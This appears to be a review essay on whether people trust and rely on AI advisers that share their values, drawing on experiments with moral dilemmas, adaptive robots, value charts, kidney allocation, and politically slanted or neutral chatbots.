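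National culture may matter less than institutions for trust in AI. One study reviewed by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that sex, age and education were strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, and that national culture was secondary. Another found that institutional safeguards, perceived benefits and risks, and understanding of AI explained trust better than sex, age and education did.

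People can also take up AI while distrusting it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, substantially more than in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily. Yet Americans remain deeply sceptical of AI, and more expect it to affect them badly than well. This shows that use can grow quickly even while people remain sceptical of AI in general. Trust may still affect use, because someone can fear what AI will do to jobs and still trust a chatbot with a recipe.

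Earle and Siegrist distinguish trust, which comes from judging that the other party shares one's values, from confidence, which comes from its past performance. A health worker who follows a chatbot's advice because it seems to share her values is showing trust, while one who follows it because its last fifty answers agreed with the training manual is showing confidence. Either can lead to cooperation, which means accepting a technology or acting on advice.

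In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003), Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher applied the distinction between trust and confidence to a survey of 1,313 Swiss citizens about electromagnetic fields in their neighbourhoods. Both affected people's willingness to accept the fields. In *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (2008), Earle and Siegrist argue that the role of trust depends mainly on how morally important people think an issue is and how much they know about it. Presumably, people would need confidence to accept a vaccination date from an AI, and more trust to accept its advice about a family that resists a hospital birth.

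To sceptics, the distinction suggests that developers should try to earn confidence through a system's track record, which is better evidence of reliability than shared values. Frequent users soon see enough of the system's answers to judge that record. Sceptics would therefore expect value similarity to matter for the first few answers, and its effect to fade as users learn how good the system is.

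An experiment by Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, gives only partial support. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the annual risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and riding a motorbike, using advice from two organisations. One organisation's figures were typically off by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. The students saw the true risk after each of the first 16 estimates, then made 16 more without feedback. A photograph and a short text introduced a representative of each organisation. One representative had answered five questions about values exactly as the student had, and the other had given the opposite answers.

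The more accurate adviser had more influence on the students, scoring about 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 means equal influence. The students also distinguished the good adviser from the bad one more clearly in their behaviour than in their stated trust. But shared values had an effect of their own, even after 16 rounds of feedback. Having an adviser of the same sex and age group also had an effect, though it was unrelated to accuracy.

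There was no significant interaction between these effects. Shared values drew students towards an adviser whether that adviser was the better or the worse one. This supports the localisers' claim that values matter alongside performance, but also the sceptics' fear that they matter regardless of performance, since five matching answers were enough to produce the effect. The advisers were human, and the task gave students no reason to care about values.

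Supporters of localisation also reply that usefulness can depend on values. A fast, accurate chatbot is of little use to a health worker if it keeps recommending things that families in her village won't do. Values may also affect use through social influence, because a village council or health ministry is unlikely to recommend a system whose priorities offend it. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, another meta-analysis, found that cultural differences between countries change how strongly beliefs about ChatGPT influence attitudes and intentions.

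Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that usefulness affected people's intention to use AI indirectly, through trust and attitudes. That gives trust a larger role than the original acceptance model does. However, this trust follows from usefulness, so it looks more like what Earle and Siegrist call confidence than trust from shared values. Better evidence would come from systems already in use, where researchers can count how many people start using them and how many continue.

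### A neutral adviser

Earle and Cvetkovich's theory assumes that people look for an adviser who wants what they want. But someone settling a quarrel with her sister may prefer an outsider to a friend because the outsider has no stake in the result. A machine might appeal to her for the same reason.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) includes one experiment in which 302 participants were more willing to have an AI check that others followed moral rules than to have it make moral decisions. AI's lack of ulterior motives was mentioned by 35% for the checking role, compared with 18% for the decision-making role. If people value an AI partly because it seems to have no motives of its own, giving it recognisable local values could make it less attractive.

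Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. This is compatible with wanting an adviser that informs people and takes no side. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, so these are first thoughts from a particular group. They also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

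An AI can answer a contested question and still be neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of a disagreement approve of, and tests answers by asking them whether they approve. In the hospital birth case, the AI would look for advice that both the mother and her reluctant relatives could accept, instead of adopting either side's priorities. Neutrality also has political backing, since in July 2025 the White House required AI for government contracts to be ideologically neutral.

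One reply is that no adviser is neutral on everything. Timoneda argues that neutrality is itself a position on how to handle political speech. For example, advice to settle Catalan independence "within the constitutional framework" sounds moderate, but the audit scored it as leaning towards Spanish unity. An answer can seem neutral in Madrid and partisan in Barcelona, so even a developer who wants a neutral system needs to understand the local dispute.

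Neutrality also tends to favour whatever already exists. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall calls this a kind of slant that could alienate some users, and suggests that companies might instead offer several models with different political views. *AI's Political Architecture* compares neutral AI to American broadcasting under the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues until its repeal in 1987. Critics said that networks responded by avoiding those issues. Similarly, Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers on abortion in Timoneda's audit. If a health worker's chatbot won't advise on the hospital birth, it in effect leaves the family's refusal in place.

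Many people doubt that AI is neutral. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,000 people in which 39% said that generative AI comes with assumptions however people use it, and 35% called it a neutral tool.

People's choices may not fit either side very well. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then offered them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons the person cared less about. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take the promotion because the extra money would help to care for the children. The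 third recommended the favoured option for reasons that matched the person's values.

People most often preferred the adviser that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision, choosing it 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. They seemed to want an adviser that argued from what they cared about, not just one that agreed with them. Park and colleagues did not offer a neutral adviser, so the study can't show whether one would have done better. Experiments that compare neutral and partisan chatbots come closer to testing that. The preference also weakened when people chose advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted none of them rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on their behalf.

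Supporters can also say that most of this evidence concerns political or personal disputes in Western countries. A person who would reject a chatbot that campaigns for a party might still want one that understands why her family consults its elders. This defence is strongest for values that nearly everyone in a place shares, and there may be fewer of these than people infer from a national average.

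### Where the views part

Supporters and sceptics disagree about five questions that evidence could help to settle:

- Does value similarity cause trust? Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that most studies of trust in technology are surveys, which reveal little about cause, and calls for more experiments.
- Does trust change behaviour? A system that scores higher on a questionnaire may have no more influence on what its users do.
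- Does the extra trust track reliability? If imitation is as cheap as sceptics say, users will follow a like-minded system's wrong advice more readily as well as its right advice, and their calibration scores won't improve.
- Does localisation bring in users and keep them? The acceptance models predict that translation, usefulness and official backing would account for most of any gain.
- Can developers match local values at all? They would have to find values that people in a place actually share, and then get a model to apply them consistently when someone asks for advice.

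## Whether people say they trust an AI more when it shares their values

In most experiments that tested the question fairly directly, people said they trusted an AI more when it shared their values. However, these experiments usually asked people to imagine a situation and gave them little besides values to judge the system by. They also matched the system to one person's values rather than a country's.

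### The first experiments

Salient value similarity theory rests mainly on surveys about human institutions. In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, which looked at medical AI, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018) noted that engineering studies had linked trust to a machine's perceived ability and integrity, but that few researchers had looked at shared values.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary an agent's values to see whether trust varied too. They recruited 89 people aged 22 to 32 through university mailing lists. Each participant filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The researchers then built five agents for each person. The first promoted the person's top two values, the second the next two, and so on.

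Participants imagined they were about to rescue a hostage from a building. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that expressed its two values. For someone who ranked security and self-direction highest, the agent with the closest values advised following protocol and handing the kidnapper to the police, but also said that how to deal with the situation was up to them.

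People should have rated the first agent as most similar to themselves, but they rated the second higher. The mixed message in that example may suggest why, since a person can value both security and independence without recognising themselves in advice that combines the two. Because the manipulation had failed, the researchers set the five categories aside and compared how much people trusted each agent with how similar to themselves they felt it was.

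The Kendall rank correlation between perceived similarity and trust was 0.46. If there were no ties, this would mean that in about 73% of pairs of ratings, the one with higher similarity also had higher trust. Perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. When people chose one agent to take into a building, more than 72% picked the one they had rated highest on both similarity and trust.

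As with the Zürich survey of risky technologies, this result can't show whether the sense of shared values or the trust came first. Clear, sensible advice could also have raised both ratings. Some people give high marks to everything, which would produce a correlation even if no one thought about values. If the manipulation had worked, the researchers would have determined which agent was similar, instead of relying on participants' impressions, and a difference in trust would have been much better evidence that similarity causes trust.

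### Agreeing with a machine about a moral dilemma

In *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020) controlled whether a self-driving car's moral values matched the participant's. The values were utilitarianism, which favours the greater good, and deontology, which condemns deliberate harm. Participants said what they would want in a version of the trolley problem, where a vehicle can stay on course and kill several people or change lanes and kill someone else. They then read that a self-driving car had made either the same choice or the opposite one, and answered questions about how much they trusted it.

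Yokoi, in *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* (a doctoral thesis on what determines trust in self-driving cars), brings together six such experiments, all from Japan.

| Participants | Dilemma | Effect of a match on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 students | A car hits five people, or changes lanes and hits one | Higher trust when both chose to save the five |
| 71 students | A car hits five people, or changes lanes and hits a woman and a baby | No clear effect when both chose to spare the woman and baby |
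| 196 students | The same | No clear effect when both chose to spare the woman and baby |
| 270 students | A car hits two people, or changes lanes and hits one | Higher trust, whichever choice they shared |
| 605 graduates | A medical AI treats one patient already at the hospital, or two who arrive later | Higher trust, whichever choice they shared |
| 609 graduates | A repeat of the second and third experiments | Higher trust, whichever choice they shared |

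The last row is the most useful because the repeat found an effect that two smaller experiments had missed. The graduates in the last two experiments were members of the public, not current students, and one of the experiments was about hospital triage, so the finding isn't limited to students or to cars.

But in these experiments, the AI and the participant agreed on a decision. It is reasonable for someone who wants a car to save five people to trust one that would do so, and to be more willing to ride in it. That doesn't show they would also think the car had better brakes. Yokoi points out that the experiments did not compare moral agreement with safety or driving accuracy, so they can't show how much each matters relative to the others.

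The results also show why it is easier to match an AI to one person's values than to a population's. About 80% of the first group wanted the car to save the five. When the alternative victims were a woman and a baby, 60% to 80% wanted it to stay on course and hit the five. A manufacturer that gave every car the majority's answer would disappoint between a fifth and two-fifths of these participants, and it couldn't predict the answer to one dilemma from the answer to another. Yokoi concludes that raising trust by matching values would be difficult in practice.

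Even when people agree with a machine's choice, they can still trust it less than a person. In the 2020 experiments, people who preferred the deontological choice trusted a car less than a human driver when both made that choice. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) found a likely reason in the 609-person repeat, *Trust in autonomous cars*. Participants thought the car was incapable of sympathy for the victims, and trusted it less as a result.

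Some moral positions also seem to reduce trust in an adviser. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust utilitarian advisers and expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans, which puts a chatbot at a disadvantage on moral questions. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extended this work to 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, despite their lower stated trust in it.

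### Robots that learn a user's priorities

A trolley problem tests one decision, but developers would match an AI to people's values by matching the priorities that guide many decisions. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing such priorities, using a computer game in which a player searches 40 sites for threats. At each site, the player can send in an armoured robot first, which is safe but takes about 15 seconds, or go straight in and risk injury. A second robot estimates the danger and recommends one of these options.

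The right choice depends on how much the player cares about health compared with time. Let w be the weight on health, from 0 to 1, so that the weight on time is 1 − w, and let q be the probability of a threat. In the researchers' simulation of the game, an injury and a delay each cost 10 points before weighting. Going straight in therefore has an expected cost of 10wq, and using the armoured robot costs 10(1 − w). Leaving aside any effect on later trust, the armoured robot is the better choice when:

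q > (1 − w)/w

A player with a weight of 0.8 on health should use it whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%, but an adviser with a weight of 0.6 would recommend it only above about 67%. Between those figures, the adviser recommends going without it, which looks reckless to the player even though the two agree about the facts.

One version of the adviser corrected this by learning the player's weight from their choices. If a player insists on the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is only 30%, the formula implies a weight on health above about 0.77, so the adviser raises its estimate. Two other versions kept their own fixed weights, though one of them also learned the player's weight and used it only to predict what the player would do.

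Twenty-four University of Michigan students played one mission with each version, without knowing which was which, and reported their trust after every site.

| | No learning | Learns but does not adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations the player's choice agreed with, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

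The gains in trust and agreement were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not, even though the researchers scored performance by each player's own priorities. With 24 players, they could have missed a modest gain. The players still thought they had done better with the adaptive version, and they found the work less demanding.

According to Bhat and colleagues, players made very similar choices with all three versions of the robot, probably because they could see the threat level for themselves. Agreement rose mostly because the adaptive robot learned to recommend what players were going to do anyway, so the rise doesn't show that they relied on it more. The study is evidence that adapting to a person's priorities raises stated trust, but much of that trust may have come from the pleasure of being agreed with.

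The simulations also suggest two limits on the effect of shared values. Mismatched values reduced trust when threats were common but had little effect when threats were rare. Even a very cautious simulated player lost trust in an equally cautious adviser when threats were rare, because the player judged each recommendation by its outcome and the armoured robot usually proved unnecessary.

### Showing people how similar an adviser is

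*Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) is the most direct test of whether value similarity itself has an effect. In the first experiment, 145 people read statements on social issues from a conservative adviser and an open-minded one, and said which was closer to their own views. Half were told that both advisers were AI systems, and half that both were human. The experiment measured perceived similarity rather than controlling it.

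The second experiment did control it. Its 116 participants completed a questionnaire on ten basic values and then saw two charts, one for each adviser. Each chart showed the participant's values as one line and the adviser's as another. The lines nearly matched for one adviser and diverged for the other.

In both experiments, participants imagined decisions in finance, healthcare and human resources. They rated how willing they would be to ask each adviser, then chose whose advice they would rather adopt and said how certain they were. The table gives the preference for the like-minded adviser as Cohen's d, calculated here as the average preference divided by how much preferences varied between people.

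| | AI advisers | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: seeking advice | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 1: adopting advice | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Experiment 2: seeking advice | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: adopting advice | 1.63 | 1.60 |

These are large effects. If the preferences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.79 to 0.92 would mean that roughly four in five people were more willing to ask the like-minded AI than the other one.

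The second experiment also separated factual judgements from value judgements. People favoured a like-minded AI about as strongly as a like-minded person on factual questions, but less strongly on value questions. The evidence for this difference was fairly good for adopting advice (p = 0.006 for the interaction) but borderline for seeking it (p = 0.053). Li and Xu suggest that value questions remind people that a machine has no genuine values, while factual questions don't.

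If that is right, it is a problem for supporters of value localisation. People have good reason to want a like-minded adviser when a question is about values, but on those questions they responded less to a like-minded AI than to a like-minded person. Averaged over AI and human advisers, the preference for like-minded advisers was about as strong on factual questions as on value questions, even though sharing someone's values doesn't in itself make an adviser more accurate. Li and Xu instead take the result as a warning that people are less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's.

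The design probably makes the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The charts drew participants' attention to similarity just before they were asked which adviser they preferred, and little else distinguished the two. A health worker who opens a chatbot sees no chart of its values. Li and Xu also excluded people who contradicted themselves or misidentified the more similar adviser. That removed only four of 120 people, so it can't explain the result, but everyone left had understood the charts. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no professional expertise in the three fields. They never dealt with a real AI system, and all the measures were self-reports.

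### What perceived value alignment measures

If users have to infer a system's values, researchers need a way to measure what they infer. Hegemann and colleagues published the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to do this in October 2026. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires and used expert ratings and user tests to reduce them to 13. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5.

The statements fall into two groups. Eight concern value understanding, which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. One example is that the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern value manifestation, which is whether the system's actions reflect those priorities. A health worker might feel that a chatbot understands her but still reject its recommendations, so she would rate it high on understanding and low on manifestation.

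Among 225 people in the US and UK, stated trust correlated with both the manifestation score (0.64) and the understanding score (0.60). The strongest correlation, 0.67, was between manifestation and the part of the trust questionnaire about reliability and competence.

To check that the scale could detect misalignment, the researchers showed people good and bad versions of the same system. In one pair, a travel agent had to plan a budget trip to London. The good version planned a trip to London, England, while the bad one chose London, Ontario, and ignored the request to keep costs down. The bad version scored almost a full standard deviation lower on manifestation and about half a standard deviation lower on understanding.

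Ignoring the budget could reflect the wrong priorities, but sending someone to the wrong continent is incompetence and has little to do with the traveller's values. The scale records both as misalignment, and one of its statements is about whether the outcome "mismatched what I had aimed for". The other pair, a careful car and one that makes a risky turn, also mixes a taste for risk with bad driving.

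Differences in how well the agent performed probably inflate the correlations too. Some of the 225 people had seen the good versions and others had seen the bad ones. Anyone who watched an agent book the wrong London would rate it low on both trust and alignment, so the two ratings would correlate even if nobody had considered the agent's values. For the same reason, a localised chatbot might have scored higher because its translation was better.

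Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score on the scale might learn to appear to understand without understanding anything. They recommend using the scale alongside measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. No one has shown that the statements form the same two groups outside the US and UK, where a developer interested in localisation would most need the scale.

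### Whether values are special

Other kinds of similarity also raise trust. *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, by Verberne, Ham and Midden, describes a 2015 experiment that put 111 people in a driving simulator with a virtual driver called Bob. For half of them, Bob's face, head movements and driving goals, such as comfort or speed, matched their own, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*. The researchers matched Bob's face to theirs by digitally morphing photographs of the participants.

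People trusted the similar Bob more than the dissimilar one, both before he drove and after they had experienced his driving. This is weak evidence that similarity matters beyond first impressions, since they had only one session in a simulator. But Verberne and colleagues changed Bob's face, movements and goals together. Only the goals resemble values, and the whole effect might have come from the face. In Twyman and colleagues' study of human advisers on risk, sharing the adviser's sex and age group also made a difference, separately from sharing values.

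If a familiar face or a local name raises trust in an AI as much as shared priorities do, a developer who wants only higher trust scores on a questionnaire has no reason to do the harder work of changing what the system recommends. To test this, researchers would have to vary the system's appearance, manner and priorities separately, and compare the effect of each with that of a difference in accuracy. Li and Xu's charts isolate the effect of values well, but they don't include another cue to compare it with.

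In their preregistered three-part study, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that two things influenced people's trust in an AI's verdict and their willingness to act on it: whether the verdict fitted their existing moral beliefs, and how positive they felt about AI in general. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in a review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that trust in AI involves both morality and performance, and that it varies between systems, people and situations.

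### When people can see the advice itself

Shared values seem to matter less when people can judge the advice itself. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people read the advisers' answers rather than a chart like Li and Xu's. The two advisers that recommended the option a person's values favoured were about equally popular, although only one gave reasons that matched those values. If shared values were attractive in themselves, that adviser should have been clearly more popular.

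Park and colleagues found that people with stronger value preferences more often chose to write messages without an AI draft. They divided participants into three groups by how strongly they favoured one value over its rival. The group with the weakest preferences wrote without a draft in 16% of choices, compared with 41% for the group with the strongest. The researchers had not set out to test this, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that matching an AI to people's values may do least to win over those with the strongest preferences.

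A study of political values found a similar result on questions of fact. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 705 US adults how much they trusted political headlines, then had them check the headlines with a chatbot and rate their trust again. One chatbot expressed left-leaning views and used left-leaning news sources, and the other was right-leaning in both respects. Both gave a verdict with reasons and citations.

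In the first of two studies, 412 people used both chatbots. Trust in a headline rose by an average of 0.93 on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed that it was true, and fell by an average of 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it as false. Whether the chatbot shared the person's politics made a negligible difference to the rise and no detectable difference to the fall. The main exception was for true headlines that favoured the other side, where a chatbot that seemed politically remote raised trust less than one that seemed only moderately different.

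These ratings show whether people believed the chatbot's answers, which isn't quite the same as trusting the chatbot. Politics clearly had much more influence on which chatbot people chose than on whether they believed its answers. In the second study, the other 293 people were allowed to choose a chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each relied on. 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Some were no doubt choosing familiar news outlets rather than a chatbot that shared their politics.

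## Whether people follow the advice of a like-minded AI more

An adviser can change a person's decision only by recommending something the person wasn't already going to do. A like-minded AI has fewer chances to do this because it agrees with its user more often. So even if people trust it more, they may make much the same decisions as they would without it.

### Deciding who gets a kidney

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this with dilemmas about who should receive a donated kidney. They randomly assigned participants to get no AI advice, or recommendations from an AI with ethical values either similar to their own or dissimilar.

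The dissimilar AI affected people's decisions more overall. But participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch if it was the similar one.

Both results can hold because the two systems disagree with people at different rates. The table uses invented numbers for 200 decisions.

| | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that differ from the person's first choice | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
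| Share of those disagreements in which the person switches | 40% | 25% |
| Decisions changed | 16 (8%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Final decisions that match the recommendation | 176 (88%) | 125 (62.5%) |

People are more likely to switch to the similar AI's advice when they disagree with it, but they would have to switch in 62.5% of those disagreements for it to change as many decisions as the dissimilar AI does.

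A developer's conclusions from these numbers depend on which row they measure. Final decisions match the similar AI's recommendations far more often, but in 160 of those 176 matches the person had already made the same choice. The same was true of much of the agreement that Bhat and colleagues' adaptive robot gained. The switching rate better measures how much weight people give to advice they would not have thought of themselves, and it is higher for the like-minded AI.

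Even the switching rate could differ for reasons unrelated to trust. An AI that weighs patients' claims much as the user does will probably disagree with the user mainly on close calls. Suppose people switch in half of the close calls and never when they feel sure, whichever AI is advising them. If 32 of the similar AI's 40 disagreements are close calls, it changes 16 decisions. If 50 of the dissimilar AI's 100 disagreements are close calls, it changes 25. These figures match the table, even though nobody gave the similar AI's advice extra weight. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how often people switch when the two systems disagree with them on equally difficult cases.

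Narayanan and colleagues found that the effect came from the values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not from people's perception that it was similar to them. The doctoral dissertation *Building Human-Aware AI* (Narayanan, 2026) likewise reports that people were more likely to rely on an AI whose recommendations reflected their values, but not on one that only claimed to share them. This is what one would expect if the close-call explanation is right, because claiming to share people's values doesn't change which cases an AI disagrees with them on. Li and Xu's charts, by contrast, had a large effect, though their participants were only imagining the decisions.

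If the finding applies more widely, a health ministry would gain little by announcing that its chatbot has local values. The chatbot's recommendations would have to reflect them.

The dissimilar AI's larger overall effect matters for the argument from self-government. People may resist a foreign model's advice more often and still let it change more of their decisions, because it disagrees with them so much. Narayanan also found that an AI's predictions can shift people's ethical preferences, and do so more strongly than predictions from other people. A government that wants to protect its citizens' values therefore has some reason to prefer a local model, even if citizens say they distrust the foreign one.

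The same result is less welcome to a developer who wants to change behaviour. A health department, for example, may want its workers to keep counselling families who resist a hospital birth. If the department adapts the chatbot to match the families' priorities, the chatbot will seldom recommend anything they object to, and it will change few of their minds.

### Stated trust compared with use of advice

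Shared values might affect what people say about an adviser more than what they do with its advice. Twyman and colleagues measured both in their experiment on human advisers and the risk of death. They measured use of advice by how close each student's estimate came to each adviser's figure. For example, if the advisers put a risk at 10 and 20 deaths per million, a student who answers 13 has given more weight to the first. They measured stated trust by asking the students at the end to rate the two types of organisation on seven-point scales.

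Twyman and colleagues found no significant difference between the like-minded adviser's advantage in the ratings and its advantage in the estimates. If shared values mainly affected what people said, the advantage would have been larger in the ratings. With 152 students, they could have missed a small difference, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the effect of shared values disappears when people have to use the advice.

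When the advisers differed in accuracy, by contrast, the more accurate one scored about 0.6 based on the students' estimates (0.5 means equal influence) but only about 0.56 based on their ratings. The students may not have fully realised how much they were favouring the better adviser. The ratings were also a cruder measure, because they relied on memory and there were only five for each type of organisation, compared with 16 estimates.

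A developer who relies on questionnaires may therefore underestimate how much accuracy matters to users compared with shared values.

Questionnaires may also exaggerate the link between shared values and trust when people have no experience of the adviser. In two earlier surveys about a nuclear waste agency, Earle and Cvetkovich found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between perceived value similarity and stated trust. Twyman and colleagues used the same value questionnaire and found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30. They suggest that the wider variety of hazards in their study may explain the difference. Their students had also seen 16 rounds of feedback on the advisers' accuracy, which gave them another basis for trust.

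### An AI that seems to support the other party

Much of the research on like-minded AI concerns American politics, where researchers can easily tell whether a system and its user are on the same side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about an AI's politics without changing the AI.

The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. After three rounds, they measured the belief again on a scale from 0 to 4.

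Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning, along with facts that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. For instance, Democrats saw a photograph of him with President Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

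| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% loss runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who abandoned their belief entirely also fell, from 34.4% with no message to 22.1% with the strongest message. The general warning made almost no difference, so people were reacting to the direction of the bias, not just to a reminder that AI can be wrong.

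In the conversation transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but the researchers found little evidence that they were more dismissive. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, while ChatGPT's effect on the belief fell by 0.22, so a survey about trust in AI would have understated how much the warning weakened ChatGPT's influence.

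Still, people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and that its maker's chief executive had ties to the other side, were influenced by it 72% as much as people who had read no such warning.

Politics mattered even less in the fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues, and made no detectable difference when a chatbot correctly rejected a false headline. This was even though most participants could tell which side the chatbot was on. Each chatbot's citations were in blue or red to show which way the source leaned.

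The chatbots' wrong answers also influenced people. In the first study, trust in a true headline fell by an average of 0.96 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot called it false, about as much as it rose when a chatbot called it true. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 points when a chatbot called it true.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why politics mattered more in the first. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending one of their own beliefs against a system meant to change it, while He and colleagues' participants were checking somebody else's headline. Both fact-checking chatbots also had to cite an independent fact-checking site where possible, which gave people a reason to accept a verdict from a chatbot aligned with the other side. Nor had anyone warned them that the chatbot was biased against them, and knowing that an AI draws on the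 other side's newspapers may put people off less than hearing that it is against their own side.

Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth studied a third possibility, an AI that takes neither side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate them. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

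The researchers then prompted models to be neutral. People were more likely to trust the neutral answers and to say they would consider using the model that wrote them. Nobody had to act on an answer, so this is evidence only about stated trust and intentions. The neutral answers may also have been better in other ways. On the death penalty, one model's original answer argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while another model's neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides. Someone who supports abolition could prefer the second answer for being more informative.

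### Attraction to similarity or aversion to hostility

These political results suggest that people may dislike an AI that seems hostile to their values without being especially drawn to one that shares them. If so, they should follow a like-minded AI and a neutral one equally, and a hostile one less. If similarity does attract people, they should follow the like-minded AI more than the neutral one.

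Many experiments can't separate these explanations because they compare a similar adviser with a dissimilar one and include no neutral comparison. These include the kidney experiment, Twyman and colleagues' study and Li and Xu's experiment with charts. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a seemingly hostile AI with one that people had read nothing about, but no group was told that ChatGPT was on its side.

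It would be useful to test a message telling people that ChatGPT favours their own party. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 0.34 points, from 1.20 to 0.86. If similarity attracts people as much as hostility repels them, this message should raise the effect by the same amount, to about 1.54. If only hostility matters, the effect should stay near 1.20, though it might rise a little because some people who saw no message, particularly Republicans, already thought ChatGPT was biased against their party.

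He and colleagues' data allow a version of this comparison, and the results suggest aversion to politically distant chatbots more than attraction to like-minded ones. On true headlines that suited the other side, politically distant chatbots were less convincing than moderately different ones, but chatbots that seemed close to a person's own views were not detectably more convincing than the moderately different ones.

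That reaction to politically distant chatbots may be sensible. If a left-leaning chatbot confirms a story that helps Democrats, a conservative can suspect that it would have confirmed the story whether or not it was true. By the same logic, a conservative chatbot that confirms the story should be especially convincing, because it goes against its own side. The study found no clear sign of that extra effect.

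The research on claimed values also fits aversion better. In Narayanan's work, people did not rely on an AI more when it claimed to share their values, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's, a claim that the AI opposed people's party made it less persuasive. The tasks were very different, so this is only suggestive, but a label may reduce an AI's influence more easily than it increases it.

The best evidence that people are drawn to like-minded AI comes from their choice of chatbot. In He and colleagues' second study, most liberals and conservatives picked the chatbot that leaned their way. They had no neutral option, though, and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, so the reputation of its news sources probably mattered too. He and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which looked at real use on the social network X and found that Republicans tended to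 choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity when they wanted something checked. Similarity may therefore matter more when people choose an AI than when they decide whether to accept its answer.

According to Hall, letting people choose models by their politics would prevent any company from dictating values to everyone, but people might end up with an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

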